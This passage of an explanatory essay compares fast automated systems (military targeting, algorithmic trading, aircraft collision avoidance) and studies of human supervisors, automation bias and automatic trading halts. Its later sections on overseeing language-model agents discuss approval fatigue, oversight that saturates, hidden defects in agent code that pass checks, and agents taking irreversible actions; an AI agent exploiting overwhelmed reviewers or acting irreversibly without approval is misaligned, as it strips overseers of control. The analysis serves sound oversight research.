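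Total civilian deaths can also rise while strikes become more precise. Suppose a military carries out 20 strikes a year that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 8 in total. New software cuts the average to 0.3 but makes targets easier to find, so the military carries out 40 strikes a year and kills 12 civilians. Deaths per strike have fallen by a quarter but total deaths have risen by half, so supporters and critics of the software could each cite an accurate figure. To judge the software, one would also have to know whether the extra 20 strikes achieved anything and whether they would have happened without the software.

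### Fast machines and hurried people

In *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, Angelo (2026) writes that bombs can now drop "faster than the speed of thought". The phrase could describe a machine that decides quickly or one that makes people decide quickly.

In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless someone intervenes, so it is a fast automated system in the strict sense. Incoming missiles move so fast that a slower system would let some through. The Vincennes crew were also hurried mainly by the threat they thought they faced, an aircraft approaching at five or six miles a minute.

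Maven does not have to be fast in this way, because buildings don't move. The Minab school would still have been there the next day. Commanders may have had military reasons to hit many targets at once, such as surprise, but a fast campaign doesn't require a quick decision about each building, since staff can check fixed targets before a war begins.

The time pressure on reviewers depends on how many targets each must check. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, though many teams work at the same time. If 50 reviewers each work 12 hours, they can spend 36 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. If software produces 5,000 targets, they have about seven minutes for each. Cutting the staff to ten would also leave about seven minutes for each of the original 1,000, so the staff cuts that Bloomberg's sources described could have hurried reviewers even if the software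 had not become faster.

Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told RTÉ that the big question is who is legally and morally responsible when AI makes a mistake in war. Responsibility is harder to determine when people approve each target but have no time to check it. Investigators could examine the rule that Patriot had followed, but with Maven they also have to find out what the reviewer saw, how long the reviewer had and whether the reviewer could realistically have refused.

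Narrower criteria for identifying missiles and working IFF equipment would have protected the Tornado without slowing the response to real missiles. For fixed targets, commanders can instead allow more time, or require someone to look at a new image when a database entry is older than a set limit.

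## Large records of fast decisions, including those where machines beat people

Records of ordinary operation are better than accident reports for estimating how often fast systems fail and how often they help. Stock exchanges record every trade, and aviation engineers have simulated huge numbers of encounters between aircraft.

### Thousands of small crashes

In 2013 the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 sudden jumps in share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. Under the definition they used, from the market-data company Nanex, a share's price has to rise or fall by at least 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, over at least ten trades, without reversing direction. A computer can find such jumps in ordinary trading data, but the definition doesn't specify who was trading or why.

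Johnson inferred that algorithms were reacting to one another, because people could hardly take part in events this short. His group's mathematical model describes how the algorithms come to behave alike and form "a cyber crowd or cyber mob", as he put it in a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013).

*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) looked for traces of such crowds of algorithms in the prices that buyers and sellers were offering. The best offer from a buyer should fall in small steps if many algorithms push the price down with small orders, and drop abruptly if one large sell order does it.

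One study found 5,529 jumps in the share prices of large US companies in 2007 and 2008. A single order moved the best price by at least 0.5% in 57% of the falls and 60% of the rises, and by enough to meet the 0.8% threshold for a jump in 40% of the falls and 45% of the rises.

Braun and colleagues say that a single order caused the largest part of the move in at least 60% of jumps, but their figures support a slightly weaker claim. The average jump was about 1.4% or 1.5%, so an order that moved the price by 0.5% might account for only a third of it. Their timestamps were also accurate only to the second. Still, enough single orders met the threshold to show that many jumps don't require a crowd of algorithms. A person or a program could have sent those orders.

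A large order moves the price further when the waiting offers are further apart. Suppose buyers are offering to take 1,000 shares at $100.00, another 1,000 at $99.99, and so on down in steps of one cent. An order to sell 5,000 shares lowers the price to $99.96, a fall of 0.04%. If the offers are 20 cents apart, the same order lowers the price to $99.20, which meets the 0.8% threshold. Braun and colleagues found that Goldman Sachs shares had many empty price levels and 124 jumps in 2008, while Apple shares had closely spaced offers and nine jumps.

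In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) repeated the count for 100 heavily traded US shares in later years. The table uses a two-second limit for all three periods because the older data were too coarse for a limit of 1.5 seconds.

| Period | Shares | Jumps | Jumps per share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | 478 | 5,529 | 5.8 |
| 2014 | 100 | 585 | 5.9 |
| 2021 | 100 | 1,564 | 15.6 |

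The rise in 2021 is partly due to American Airlines, whose shares had 444 jumps on 28 January during a short squeeze, when rising prices force people who had bet on a fall to buy. The spread of algorithms may have made jumps more common even though the rates in the first two rows are similar. The first period included a financial crisis, and the later samples contained only shares that are easy to trade, so either difference could hide an increase.

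Henrichs and colleagues found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before a jump began. They think traders cancel their offers, which leaves some price levels empty, and an order then skips past those levels. This explanation works equally well for people and machines, since either can cancel an offer. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* instead attributes the jumps to market rules, in particular a type of order that lets a trader sweep through many price levels on one exchange. Braun and colleagues report that such orders started about 68% of the jumps in that study.

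Fast traders may still make a jump worse. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that high-frequency traders set off the jumps, but found that they traded in the same direction once one had begun. The researchers also warn that the answer depends on the definition of a jump. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, studied shocks in 350 companies' shares over 18 months in 2014 and 2015 and attributed them mainly to hybrid firms, which mostly trade for clients but may use similar technology to high-frequency traders.

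A price jump is often a small failure to predict a downstream effect, whoever sends the order. A program that checked how many offers were waiting could split its order or pause. The fund's program in the Flash Crash had no such check. The harm is usually brief, but around 30% of the jumps in 2007 and 2008 had recovered by less than a fifth after 100 trades, while about a quarter had almost reversed after a single trade.

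### Cheaper trading, with worse bad moments

Most trading takes place outside these jumps, when fast traders can save other investors money. The usual measure is the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. An investor who buys a share and immediately sells it loses the spread.

Brogaard and Garriott (2019), in *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, studied a new Canadian exchange, Alpha, as 11 high-frequency traders joined it over four years. Spreads improved for everyone else as these traders arrived. The study is more informative than a snapshot because it covered the same exchange with few fast traders and then with many.

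However, high-frequency traders can either supply liquidity by leaving offers for others to accept or demand it by accepting offers, including outdated ones, as in the London races. Public records don't show which they are doing. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) used private Nasdaq records from 2009, which identify the high-frequency traders in 120 shares, to train a model to recognise both activities from 24 public measures, such as volume and volatility. They then applied the model to 8,314 US shares from 2010 to 2023.

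A one-standard-deviation rise in liquidity supply was associated with 28% lower spreads, and the same rise in liquidity demand was associated with 38% higher spreads. Studies that combine the two can therefore find almost any effect, depending on the mixture. The researchers warn against reading the percentages as precise causal effects, since traders also choose where to be active based on market conditions.

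The model's predictions passed several tests. Its estimates of high-frequency trading fell after one exchange introduced a deliberate delay in 2017 and rose after another improved its data feed in 2011. A version trained on Paris data from 2009 was as accurate for 2017 as for 2010.

Average spreads can also hide rare but severe shortages. Suppose the spread on a $100 share is 2 cents in 99 minutes out of 100 and $1.02 in the other one. The average is 3 cents, which looks better than a constant spread of 5 cents. But an investor who has to sell in the bad minute pays 51 times as much as one who can wait.

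Many real markets have moved in this direction. *Through stormy seas* (Aliyev, Aquilina and colleagues, 2024) examined more than two billion observations of spreads in shares, government bonds and currencies. Average spreads have fallen since the 1990s in all three. Extreme spreads have become more frequent and severe in US and Japanese shares and in all the government bond markets, but not in European shares or in currencies. In shares and currencies, more algorithmic trading went with lower average spreads but also with a greater tendency towards extreme ones.

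They then simulated the cost to US investors under 2023 conditions. The more uneven spreads add about $400 million a year if 20% of trading can't be delayed to get a better spread, and up to $1 billion if 30% can't. People are most likely to be in a hurry during a crisis.

Researchers disagree about whether fast traders stay when markets fall. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) found that fast traders consumed liquidity during crashes, even when the exchange was rewarding them for supplying it. Slower traders bought instead, at a discount. Ibikunle and colleagues found that fast traders' supply of liquidity was resilient during the COVID-19 crisis, when its association with lower spreads became 28% stronger. Both findings can be right, because a firm can leave for one minute and return, and a daily measure would hardly show its absence.

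*Algorithmic Trading Regulation and Stock Market Liquidity* (2026) reports that China's 2024 restrictions on program trading narrowed spreads, mainly while share prices were falling. This seems to contradict the Canadian result, but the two markets may have had different proportions of traders who supplied liquidity and traders who demanded it. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of many such studies, concludes that the benefits of trading machines depend on how common they are, how fast they decide and how good their information is.

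### A collision avoidance system that plans in advance

The TCAS collision warning system, whose advice one crew disregarded over Überlingen, has a much better record than that accident suggests. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations that compared the same encounters with and without TCAS. The system cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and by a factor of about 62 when both carried it and their crews followed its advice.

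TCAS predicts each aircraft's path as a straight line and assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds. Hand-written rules handle the exceptions, but they became hard to change because a small correction could affect the system's behaviour in situations nobody had in mind. The rules also produced many needless alerts. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that in some situations more than 80% of alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

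Its successor, ACAS X, compares possible futures instead. The version for airliners works like this:

1. Engineers describe an encounter with five quantities: the difference in height, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the last advice given, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. Dividing these into intervals gives as many as 10 million states.
2. The possible actions are the advice the system can give, such as to climb, descend or level off, or no advice.
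3. A near collision has a very high cost. Giving advice has a small cost, as does strengthening or reversing it.
4. A model gives the probability of each possible next state. It allows for random changes in the other aircraft's path and for pilots who respond early, late or not as expected.
5. A computer starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards, calculating the expected cost of every action in every state.
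6. The aircraft carries the finished table. Once a second, the system estimates the current state from its sensors and looks up the action with the lowest cost.

The fifth step relies on the Bellman equation, according to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022). Written with costs, it is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current state, a is an action, C is the immediate cost and P is the probability that s′ comes next. The sum covers every possible next state, and the minimum covers every action a′ available in that state. The total cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the average cost of what may follow, assuming the system chooses the best action from then on. The computer has already calculated the later costs because it works backward from the end.

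### A worked example of the table

Suppose two aircraft fly at numbered levels and collide if they are at the same level when their paths cross. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000. If the system gives no advice, their difference in level stays the same half the time and otherwise changes by one, up or down with equal chance. Advising a climb carries a penalty of 10 per step and raises the aircraft by one level 80% of the time, but the other 20% of the time the pilot is slow and nothing changes. Advising a descent works the same way in the other direction.

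With one step left and both aircraft at the same level, giving no advice has an expected cost of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. Climbing has an expected cost of 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210. If the aircraft is already one level above the other, climbing one more step makes it safe at a cost of 10.

These results are all the computer needs for the step before. From the same level with two steps left, climbing costs 10 + 0.2 × 210 + 0.8 × 10 = 60. Continuing backwards gives these figures for aircraft at the same level:

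| Steps left | Expected cost of no advice | Expected cost of climbing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 210 | Climb or descend |
| 2 | 110 | 60 | Climb or descend |
| 3 | 36 | 32 | Climb or descend |
| 4 | 23 | 28 | Wait |

With four steps left, the system does better to wait, because the aircraft may drift apart by themselves and there is still time to act if they don't. Waiting can also prevent the system from advising a climb just before the other aircraft climbs too. Nobody wrote a rule about waiting, and the real ACAS X table contains the same feature, which surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years.

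The sensors may not show exactly where the aircraft are. Suppose that, with two steps left, the aircraft is equally likely to be at the same level as the other or one level above it. The system doesn't have to determine which is true before it gives advice. It averages the two entries for each action, which gives an expected penalty of 36 for climbing, 84 for no advice and 120 for descending, so it advises a climb.

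The full calculation accounts for more possible flight paths than there are particles in the universe, but Kochenderfer and colleagues completed it in about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The table occupied about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system only averages and compares stored numbers, so it gives advice quickly.

The same approach avoids an assumption behind MCAS, that pilots would respond in time. ACAS X accounts for many possible delays, weighted by probability. In a simplified version where every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the system gives no advice in the last five seconds before a possible collision, because it could no longer help. When the engineers allowed for faster responses, advice became worthwhile within those five seconds.

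### What the testing found

Kochenderfer and colleagues tested ACAS X on recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters and on simulated ones. Compared with TCAS, it reduced collision risk by 47% and gave 40% fewer alerts. It gave 78% fewer alerts for aircraft intentionally flying 1,000 feet apart vertically.

The system did worse when aircraft approached parallel runways, giving 38% more advice than TCAS. Its table accounted for every future in the model that produced it, but the engineers hadn't included these approaches in that model. More computing would not have helped until someone added them or supplied information about what the other pilots intended to do.

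The penalties also needed adjustment. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of repeated testing and tuning, in which regulators, manufacturers and pilots' groups had to agree on how many unnecessary alerts were acceptable for a given gain in safety. Even the measure of a near collision, coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, is a proxy, and fewer than one in ten such events would be an actual collision. The proxy is useful because it is easy to measure and includes every collision.

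Some requirements were hard to fit into the table, so the system adds further penalties when it looks up an action. One penalty discourages advice to descend when the aircraft is already low, which MCAS did not account for.

Simulation alone could not find every fault. Engineers flew 279 scripted encounters and then evaluated the system for nine months on flights across the United States. They found that its alerts and tracking needed further changes. They also used a learning program to search for the most likely ways the system could fail, because ordinary simulation rarely produces a near collision.

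It would take decades to confirm from crash records that a system had halved the risk of mid-air collisions, because they are so rare. Jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year and have about one collision per 650 million hours, or one every nine years. Halving the risk would change this to one every 17 years.

The collision rate for jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100 between 1970 and 2025, while traffic grew eightfold. Air traffic control, radar and training also improved in that time, so the drop can't be credited to collision avoidance systems alone. The collision rate for small private aircraft in the United States is about 160 times higher than for jet airliners. Most of these aircraft lack collision avoidance systems, but they also fly more often by sight and near busy small airports, so the difference doesn't measure how much the systems help.

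TCAS also has limits when it works as designed. Katz and colleagues say it worked as designed in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington. They argue that the accident shows helicopters need their own version of ACAS X. The airliner version is already in service, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, and Europe approved it in March 2025. The NTSB has recommended that regulators require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and that airlines fit it to existing ones.

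### Why some fast systems succeed

ACAS X has a narrow task, and five quantities describe most of what matters in an encounter. Engineers tested its consequence model against recorded flights before anyone relied on its advice. The failure near parallel runways shows how much the system depended on which situations that model covered.

It also only has to predict less than a minute ahead, so forecast errors have little time to accumulate. Nearly everyone agrees that a collision is far worse than an unnecessary climb, even if they disagree about how many unnecessary climbs to accept. Modern airbags share these advantages.

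A high-frequency trader that supplies liquidity also has to predict only moments ahead, which helps explain why it can offer narrow spreads profitably. But unlike a collision avoidance system, it can withdraw when it is most needed, such as in a crash, and it doesn't pay for the harm that others suffer as a result.

These conditions don't require fixed code. An ACAS X table has too many entries for a person to read, and researchers have compressed it into neural networks. They could then use mathematical methods to check, for example, that a network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below. This check is possible because engineers can state the right answer for that situation. Nobody has a comparable list of states for a language-model agent with access to someone's email, or an agreed measure of how bad each mistake would be.

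## Evidence on human supervisors and automatic stops

Engineers could work out the best responses for ACAS X before any aircraft carried it. Nobody can fully do this for a trading program or a language-model agent, so operators usually rely on a person to watch the system or an automatic rule to stop it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest to the operator. This often includes handling failures, which the operator hasn't practiced because the system is automated.

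Manual skills fade when people don't use them. An operator who was once an expert may overcorrect after taking over and make the process oscillate, much like the supervisor with old data in the earlier delay calculation. Operators also need time to learn what the process is doing, and they don't have it when they must take over suddenly. In manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

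Bainbridge also cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled.

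Her most serious objection is that a supervisor can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it makes them faster than a person and uses more information. The supervisor can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable overall. If the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it's unclear why the supervisor's judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

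Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time a failure allows:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically.
- If the process can be left alone for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong.
- If a failure is somewhat faster, a well-practised manual response may buy time.
- If a failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic. Where that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

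The redesigned MCAS follows the last of these rules, since a monitor now acts without waiting for the pilots. Bainbridge argued from other people's studies, mostly of industrial plants, and her half-hour limit is too absolute, because people usually miss more signals as time passes but don't miss all of them. Her argument also implies that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

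### Taking back control of a car

Driving simulators provide the best measurements of how quickly people can take over from automation. In 2019 Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration.

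Takeover times vary widely around the average of 2.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at 70 miles per hour when nothing was wrong, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. These drivers had no reason to rush, so the longest times don't show how people would respond in an emergency. Even so, they show that a designer who plans for the average driver will leave many others too little time.

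Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver first touches the controls, when the driver may not yet be driving well. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving, which fits the clumsiness Bainbridge expected.

### Following a machine's advice

Supervisors who have time to act may still accept a bad recommendation. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether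 to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

The robot disagreed with participants at random in half of the trials. It had told them that it could be wrong, but they didn't know that its advice was random.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
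| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

If people are right 72% of the time and a robot contradicts them at random, the robot is wrong in 72% of those disagreements. Participants could not discover this because nobody told them whether their answers were correct. They were also only moderately confident in their own memories, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing their answers was reasonable given that belief, but they were mistaken to assume, without any evidence, that the robot was competent.

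The images went by quickly, but participants could take as long as they liked to decide. The experiment therefore shows that people can defer to a machine even without a deadline. Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task didn't resemble real military procedures and that their participants weren't trained for such work.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final version 2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received a suggestion said to come from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers also measured each participant's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

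People with the least AI background changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's suggestions, those with a moderate background after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. The researchers compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Because some of the suggestions were right, changing an answer was not always a mistake, and these rates are only indirect evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The harder rounds gave people less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the study can't isolate the effect of time.

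In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They counted how often each group followed wrong advice in the easier rounds where an AI system contradicted the participant. The public did so in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%, but the AI's advice was right in some of the rounds. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the public would follow it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

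The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whether it was a machine or a person. Their training may explain this, but the study can't prove it, because the cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and had done much better in the practice rounds. The analysis does adjust for practice scores.

Participants followed wrong advice far less often here than in the drone experiments. One likely reason is that in the easier rounds they could compare the aircraft with a guide to its wings and tail, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. If so, supervisors need independent evidence about each decision more than they need general warnings about trusting machines.

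Both groups also rejected correct advice, in about 45% of the trials. Training people to be more suspicious could make this worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. The review found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams lost accuracy mainly in decision tasks and when the AI was better than the person, and gained accuracy when the person was better. A supervisor with worse judgment than the AI can therefore lower average accuracy, but might still be worth having to prevent a rare disaster.

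What people say about machines may not predict how they respond to them. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 study of military decision-making, found that participants who received a robot's ethical advice often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none described following the advice blindly. Probably few of Holbrook's participants would have said they followed advice blindly either.

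### Supervising language-model agents

Agents create a different problem, because the supervisor often has to find a mistake in a long piece of work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

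Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects that had a usable result. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company would have learned very little about missed defects by asking its supervisors whether they were sure.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This supports Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, since experience with agents did not make up for a lack of programming skill.

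Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The extra time may not be why they succeeded, because repairing a defect takes time after it's found. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that measures typing could therefore wrongly flag a careful supervisor as idle. Gaze and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

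A recent failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After participants saw the results of their first three solutions, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could also explain the improvement.

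Real supervisors see far more requests than the people in this study did. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one step after another stop reading what they approve. They recommend rotating supervisors, preserving time for unassisted work, and designing agents to interrupt people at important moments. Their position paper doesn't measure how well these recommendations work together.

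Prolonged use could also change the supervisor's own standards. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after they stopped using it. A supervisor who has learned from the system what is normal is less able to notice its mistakes.

### How many supervisors does an agent need?

Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways systems of agents can fail. For example, suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a careful check takes two minutes. Checking every action takes 1,200 minutes of work per hour, which requires 20 reviewers working without breaks, or 24 if each works 50 minutes an hour.

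Even 20 reviewers can't preserve the agent's speed if each action depends on the one before, because only one action can be reviewed at a time. The agent normally takes six seconds per action. If it has to wait another two minutes for each approval, it completes fewer than 29 actions an hour.

A company could check fewer actions. Suppose 12 of the 600 are irreversible, such as sending a payment or deleting a file with no backup.

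| What reviewers check | Checks per hour | Reviewers needed | Irreversible actions checked in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 600 | 20 | All |
| A random 5% | 30 | 1 | 5% on average |
| Irreversible actions only | 12 | 0.4 | All |
| Irreversible actions and 18 others chosen at random | 30 | 1 | All |

Random checks are poor at preventing individual mistakes. If 1% of the agent's actions are harmful, it takes six harmful actions an hour. A reviewer who checks 5% of actions and recognises every harmful one among them will still let about 19 harmful actions through, on average, before finding one. If the reviewer recognises only 39% of the harmful actions checked, as in the programming study, the average rises to about 50, which the agent would take more than eight hours to reach. Sampling works better for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, so that its makers can correct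 it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this "systemic oversight" and distinguish it from stopping a single decision in real time.

Checking only irreversible actions is much more efficient and gives the reviewer time to spend five minutes on each. But somebody has to identify those actions correctly, and an agent that can't foresee an effect may not know that it is permanent. Fixed rules, such as requiring approval for every payment above a certain amount, are safer than letting the agent decide. Harm can also build up from actions that each seem reversible. For example, a trading program can buy back shares it sold, but only at the current price.

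The average workload can be misleading too. If all 12 requests arrive within a minute, a lone reviewer who spends two minutes on each won't reach the last one for more than 20 minutes. Unless the agent can wait safely, the reviewer will be under pressure to approve requests without reading them. People who approve targets suggested by Maven can face the same pressure.

### Automatic trading halts

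Fatigue doesn't affect an automatic stop, which needs only a measurable trigger and a safe state to stop in. Stock markets have tested such rules more thoroughly than any other field, with mixed results.

After the Flash Crash, which ended during a five-second pause, US regulators introduced price limits for individual securities. If a price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for at least five minutes. The rule's hardest test came on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent US shares down sharply at the opening. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission counted 1,278 halts in 471 securities that day. Most of those securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single share.

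The halts probably prevented some trades at absurd prices, but they also disrupted the arbitrage that normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. With many shares halted or not yet open, arbitrageurs couldn't tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves against a further fall, so many withdrew. Some funds briefly lost more than a third of their price while their holdings fell far less. Some halts also interrupted trading when prices were already recovering. Each halt followed its rule, but the rule applied to each security separately. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt.

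China's experience was worse. From January 2016, its exchanges paused for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved by 5%, and closed for the day if it moved by 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both limits. On 7 January it fell 5% within about 15 minutes of the opening. After the pause, it reached 7% in a minute or two, and by 10 a.m. the market had closed for the day. Regulators suspended the rule that night, saying it had produced a "magnet effect".

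A trading halt can speed up selling because investors want to get out before it starts. Suppose an investor needs to sell today. Selling immediately means accepting a price 0.5% lower than waiting for calmer trading would bring, but being locked in overnight by a halt would cost 3%. Waiting is better as long as the chance of a halt is below one in six. If the chance rises to 20%, this investor sells, as does everyone in the same position. Their sales push the index closer to the limit that triggers the halt, which gives more patient investors a reason to sell too. This can happen without panic, and a trading program could do the same calculation in microseconds.

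*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the prospect of a trading halt lowers prices, makes them more volatile near the limit and raises the chance of reaching it. The Chinese rule was especially prone to this because the threshold for pausing trading was only two percentage points from the threshold for closing the market.

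Halts don't always have this effect. In March 2020 the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, and each time US trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index never reached the next limit, at 13%, and a working group of exchanges and other firms found no significant magnet effect. The US rule leaves a much larger gap between limits and closes the market for the day only after a fall of 20%. However, the two crises differed in many other ways, and nobody can observe what would have happened in either without the halts.

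### Deliberate delays

Some exchanges slow trading all the time instead of stopping it in emergencies. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives its own software time to update certain orders before a fast trader can exploit an outdated price. The delay is about 12 times as long as the fastest response in the London data, but only about 1/600 of the time a person needs to react.

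The effect of a delay depends as much on who has to wait as on how long they wait. In 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds, but exempted some traders posting offers. Chen, Foley and colleagues found that these traders could use the delay to withdraw their offers when they saw trades on other exchanges, which raised costs for investors across the market. Researchers at the Bank of Canada studied the same change and found no evidence that it affected costs across the market. A delay can make a race less profitable, but it doesn't give any program information about the harm its orders may do. It would also have had little effect on a program like the one that sold 75,000 contracts in 2010.

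### What the law requires

US military policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Kahn and colleagues still cited as current policy in May 2026, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires training, realistic testing and controls that operators can readily understand. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend against sudden or massed attacks. Supervisors have the least time during such attacks, though a slower defence could fail to stop them.

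The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules, but it doesn't apply to military systems. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Human supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output, and stop it safely. The act entered into force in August 2024, and Article 14 was originally due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Whether Article 14 already applies to a given system depends on whether that postponement has become law.

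The experiments give some support to the requirements for training and understandable controls. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, and skilled programmers found more defects. The experiments give less support to relying on awareness of automation bias, because in the programming study the people who missed defects felt sure of their work even though the researchers had warned them about the limits of the check.

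Neither law sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of decisions per supervisor. A company could therefore appoint one trained person with a working stop button to watch an agent that takes 600 actions an hour. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A company could test this by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many its supervisors stop in time.
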